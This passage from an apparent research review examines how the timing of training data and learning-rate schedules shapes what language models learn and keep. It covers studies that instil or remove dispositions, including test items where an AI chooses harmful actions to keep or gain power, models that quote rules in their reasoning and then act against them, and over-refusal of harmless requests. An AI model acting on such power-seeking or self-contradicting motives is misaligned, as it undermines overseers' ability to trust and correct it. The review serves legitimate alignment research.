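### Where new data have the most effect

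To find the best position for valuable data, Bergsma and colleagues trained models with 610 million weights on 45 billion tokens of general text and 5 billion tokens of a code-rich mixture. For each of three learning-rate schedules, they trained ten models, putting the code mixture in a different tenth of the run each time. They also measured how well a finished model trained on a uniform mixture predicted its training batches. The best place for the code was always the tenth whose batches this model predicted best.

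One schedule cut the learning rate to 1% of its peak after 70% of the steps. The code mixture helped more just before this cut than after it, even though the loss fell quickly after the cut. Even when the rate fell smoothly to zero, the finished model best predicted the batches it had trained on slightly before the end.

To predict this pattern, they combined each update's share with their correction for early batches. The finished model's advantage on a batch is then proportional to

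√(share of the update) × tᵐ

where t is the fraction of training completed at that point and m is a number fitted to smaller models. With m = 2, for example, the correction cuts the advantage of a batch from halfway through the run to a quarter.

Bergsma and colleagues tested the correction on two models with 3.9 billion weights that received the same data at the same learning rates. One started from random weights, and the other had already trained on about 900 billion tokens. The updates had the same shares in both models, but t stayed close to 1 for the second, so the formula predicted that the second model's early batches would fade less. The measurements closely matched the predictions. This suggests that a mature network retains new learning better than a young one, although the measure concerns particular batches of text and a habit may behave differently.

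The same experiment included a late change of data. The second model's learning rate had already fallen to zero, and the researchers raised it again for 18 billion more tokens. They added 1.3 billion tokens rich in mathematics, either halfway through this extra training or at the end. Adding them halfway worked better at all three learning rates they tried, though the differences were small. At the highest rate, the model ended up worse at mathematical text than before the extra training, even when the data were added halfway.

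Llama 3 is an extreme case. Its developers tried finishing the training of two models on practice problems for mathematics tests, which greatly improved the model with 8 billion weights but not the one with 405 billion. Bergsma and colleagues point out that the larger model's final stage used 40 million tokens in batches of 16 million. That is about three updates, at a learning rate that started at 0.0000008 and fell to zero. The larger model may also have had less to learn from the problems, but so few updates at so low a rate could hardly have taught it anything, and they could not have removed anything either.

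The best time to bring in new data also depends on when the learning rate starts to fall. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports more than 250 runs. The main model had 630 million weights and had trained on 200 billion tokens of web text. It then trained on another 21 billion tokens, of which a fixed share, between 10% and 48%, was mathematical.

The best time to introduce new data can depend on the learning-rate schedule. When the rate fell throughout this second stage, the model learned the mathematics better if the researchers introduced it early and mixed it with web text. When the rate stayed constant, the model learned it better if they saved it for the end and trained on it alone.

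The researchers then kept each data schedule fixed and varied only when the learning rate began to fall. In all 19 sets of runs, the best results came from keeping the rate at its peak well after the mathematics had entered and lowering it only over the last 10% to 40% of the remaining steps. This worked better than keeping the rate constant or starting to lower it as soon as the new data arrived. A high rate lets the new data make large changes, and the short fall at the end removes much of the noise.

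These results measure how well the model learned the new material. The loss on web text is a better measure of how much it retained of the old. That loss generally rose as the final stretch moved from a mixture towards pure mathematics, whether the learning rate was falling or constant. This fits the addition experiment, in which Hetherington and Seidenberg preserved more of the early sums by phasing them out gradually. However, a higher loss on old text shows only that the behaviour got worse, and the researchers did not test how fast the model could recover.

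For the French problem, these results and the arithmetic both suggest that the developer should drop the offending pages completely while the learning rate is still high, keep it high for most of the remaining training, and lower it only near the end. This gives weight decay and noise a greater effect, but it also disturbs things the model should keep more.

A developer who has missed that opportunity might try to compensate by using a larger share of new data. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* tested this with models of 70 million and 160 million weights, trained on 128 billion tokens in total. Code entered the mixture at points ranging from 12 billion to 105 billion tokens, and made up 10% to 80% of the data from then on. The paper compared the models by their loss on code.

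The best result came from introducing 80% code early. When the code was introduced after 105 billion tokens, 80% was substantially worse than 10%. Results also worsened from 10% code introduced after 42 billion tokens to 20% after 63 billion and 30% after 84 billion. If each mixture ran to the end, these three models were trained on about 8.6, 13.0 and 13.2 billion tokens of code, so a shortage of code does not explain the worse results from later starts.

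The researchers suggest that the network becomes less able to adapt as pretraining goes on. But their learning rate followed a cosine curve, so a late start also meant a low rate. If the curve ended at zero, the rate after 105 billion tokens was only about 8% of its peak. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the network's age from that of the learning rate. A low rate would explain why the models learned little from code added late, but it less easily explains why a larger amount of it did harm. After an abrupt change, a network may have too little time to settle before the rate falls too low.

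Some evidence also suggests that networks become easier to disturb the longer they train. Springer and colleagues (2025) found that longer pretraining can make a model lose more of its general abilities in later fine-tuning. Rofin and colleagues attribute this to the fall in the learning rate, which lets the network settle where the loss is more sharply curved.

A simple valley with curvature h shows why. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the network's distance from the bottom by 1 − ηh. If ηh is greater than 2, the network overshoots by more each time and leaves the valley. It can therefore settle in a narrow valley only when the learning rate is low enough. Fine-tuning steps of a given size then do more damage to what it learned earlier. The threshold is exact only for plain gradient descent in such a valley, and the evidence that language models trained with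 Adam behave similarly is indirect.

Both findings can be true. A low learning rate at the end of a run changes old structure little, but raising the rate again afterwards may disturb that structure more than the same rate would earlier in the run. This could help a developer remove something, but the damage is not specific to the unwanted structure. The loss of general ability in these experiments was also measured with test scores, which cannot show whether the ability was erased or only suppressed.

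### Dispositions learned midway through a run

During midtraining, some developers add documents that describe how a good AI system acts, to influence how the model will behave. Several recent studies test whether a disposition instilled this way survives post-training. They ask whether late data can install a disposition rather than remove one, but they are relevant here because an unwanted disposition would have to pass through the same later stages.

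Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, built a task in which a model assigns crews to trading voyages in an invented world. The model can follow a charter, a set of rules about fair allocation that never mentions cost, or pick the cheapest crew. The largest model tested, GLM-4.5-Air, has about 110 billion weights. One copy trained on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another on the same amount about dispatchers who maximise profit. Both copies then trained on instruction-following and on 8,192 worked examples of the task.

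In the first version of these examples, the charter and the profit motive always led to the same choice. In later tests where the two conflicted, the charter model followed the charter 90% of the time and the profit model chose profit 92% of the time. Each model's midtraining had determined how it generalized from the ambiguous examples.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with cases in which the opposite motive won. Charter choices fell from 90% to 13%, and profit choices in the other model fell from 92% to 46%. Across model sizes and up to a billion tokens of midtraining, the mix of worked examples influenced behaviour more than the amount of midtraining did.

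Just 164 examples could have this effect because the other 8,028 fitted both motives equally well, so training on them did not counteract the shift towards the other motive. The profit motive was harder to remove, perhaps because the models had already learned from ordinary text that cheaper is better.

The later training changed which motive decided the charter model's choices, but it did not remove the model's knowledge of the charter. The model could still state the rules, and its answers still expressed a preference for following them over making a profit about as often as those of the model trained without the conflicting examples. In a related experiment with reinforcement learning, models that wrote out their reasoning sometimes quoted phrases from the charter and then chose the cheapest crew.

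That result suggests that a developer might be able to change unwanted behaviour with a small number of well-chosen examples, provided the developer can construct situations in which the unwanted motive and the desired one lead to different choices. But a model can go on describing a motive it no longer acts on, so its own account of its preferences is a poor test of whether the motive has been removed. Baines and colleagues did not measure how quickly the charter motive would come back, and most of their results come from a single run in each condition.

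Dispositions lasted much better in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 500 billion tokens, then midtrained them on 50 billion more. In some runs, about 1% of the text was artificial documents in which AI systems behave well, or badly, in high-stakes situations. The test questions offered a choice between a good action and a harmful one that would help an AI keep or gain power. Before post-training, the model trained without these documents chose the harmful action 45% of the time. Documents about good behaviour lowered this to 9%, and documents about bad behaviour raised it to 51%.

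All the models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on text about good behaviour chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The researchers next trained the models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. The rates stayed roughly the same as at the end of post-training, regardless of the pretraining data.

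The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the 728 million tokens contained nothing that opposed the disposition, while the 164 examples opposed it directly. The further training also lasted only about 700 steps, with about a million tokens in each batch and a learning rate that peaked at 0.00008. If weight decay was 0.1, it would have shrunk a weight that received no gradient by only about 0.3%. A bad disposition would probably have lasted just as well, so a developer cannot expect unrelated training of this length to remove one.

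Tice and colleagues also varied when the documents appeared. For some models they appeared throughout pretraining and midtraining, for some only in midtraining, and for some only in an extra billion tokens at the end, half of which came from the new documents. After post-training, models trained on documents about good behaviour throughout chose the harmful action 13.2% of the time. Models trained on them only at the end chose it 15.2% of the time, although they had less than a tenth as many of the documents.

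The learning rate was not low here, so this result need not contradict the idea that late data come too late to have much effect. The researchers raised the rate from 0.000012 at the end of pretraining to 0.000225 for midtraining, let it fall to zero, then raised it to 0.000225 again for the last billion tokens. That final stage, about 240 steps, was enough to install most of the disposition, but with a weight decay of 0.1 it would have shrunk an idle weight by only about 0.3%. Installing a disposition and wearing away an old one can take very different amounts of training, even at the same learning rate.

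After post-training, models that had been trained on documents about bad behaviour throughout the run chose the harmful action less often than the ordinary model. Adding such documents only late in the run could instead produce an increase in harmful choices that survived post-training. This may be because early exposure to bad behaviour helps a model to recognise it, which gives post-training a clearer target. If the pattern is general, a bad disposition acquired late in the run may be harder to correct than one acquired early. But each condition had only one training run, and the researchers say they cannot yet explain several of these dynamics.

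Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mid-Training*, also found that later training left a disposition mostly intact. They trained small Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models on about 200 million tokens of documents and written-out reasoning covering harmful requests and ordinary tasks. In the three Qwen3 models, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 25–34% to 5–8%.

The models largely kept this caution after supervised fine-tuning on general data alone. They kept much of it through reinforcement learning with no reward for safety, while models without the midtraining lost considerably more. Again, little in the later data opposed the disposition. The midtraining data also included complete answers to harmful requests in conversation format, so the models had been trained directly on the tested behaviour. Baines and colleagues found that such direct training matters. When they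 replaced examples of a charter rule in action with descriptions of models following it, the benefit of midtraining for that rule shrank.

Evidence from larger developers is mixed too. Baines and colleagues cite two studies. Kutasov and colleagues (2026), at Anthropic, found that the effects of training on documents about a model's principles could last through reinforcement learning. Korbak and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI, found that the effects of such midtraining tended to disappear when the model later learned to reason at length. The amount and type of later training probably matter as much as when the model acquired the disposition.

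### Changes made early in the run

The idea that early training has lasting effects goes back to work on image recognition. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (2019), Achille, Rovere and Soatto trained classifiers on blurred photographs and later switched to sharp ones. Networks switched early caught up with those trained only on sharp images, but networks switched late remained less accurate even after long training on sharp images. The researchers compared this to animals and people whose sight never fully develops because of an early eye defect.

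Networks recovered much better from other early defects, such as training on upside-down images. So the lasting harm came from missing fine detail while the basic features were forming, not from wrong data in general. A habit of answering in French probably depends less on those features, so this result is only weak evidence that the habit would be permanent.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained language models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens and varied when they introduced safety data. These data included harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger, and conversations in which an assistant refuses harmful requests. In some versions, a special token also marked harmful text. They added the safety data at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Until then, the models trained only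 on text that the researchers had classed as safe.

The best time to introduce the safety data depended on the decoding method used with the finished model. With standard decoding, which picks each token at random from the few most likely, models that started on the safety data after 20% or 60% of training were the safest, both before and after they were trained to follow instructions. Before instruction training, the models that never received safety data were the least safe, which suggests that avoiding harmful text altogether did not prepare them to handle it.

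The ranking changed with SafeBeam, a decoding method that builds several possible answers at once and drops those in which the model predicts that the harmful-text token will come next. With this method, the models trained on safety data from the start did best. They had trained with the token for longest, and their internal activity separated safe from harmful text more clearly. Starting early also made the models less likely to refuse harmless requests.

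The researchers then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics. Under standard decoding, the models that had started on safety data at 0% or 20% of the run were now safest, so the advantage of waiting until 60% did not last. Starting at 20% worked well before and after fine-tuning, but that is one of four settings in a small model. Models that started later were also trained on less safety data, so these results do not isolate the effect of timing.

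These models had no unwanted habit to lose, because the first phase contained only safe text. Reversing the schedule, with the harmful text first and the safe text from 20% or 60% of the run onwards, would come closer to the French problem. The learning rate would have to be the same after each switch, or the effect of how long the network had already trained would again be mixed with the effect of the learning rate.
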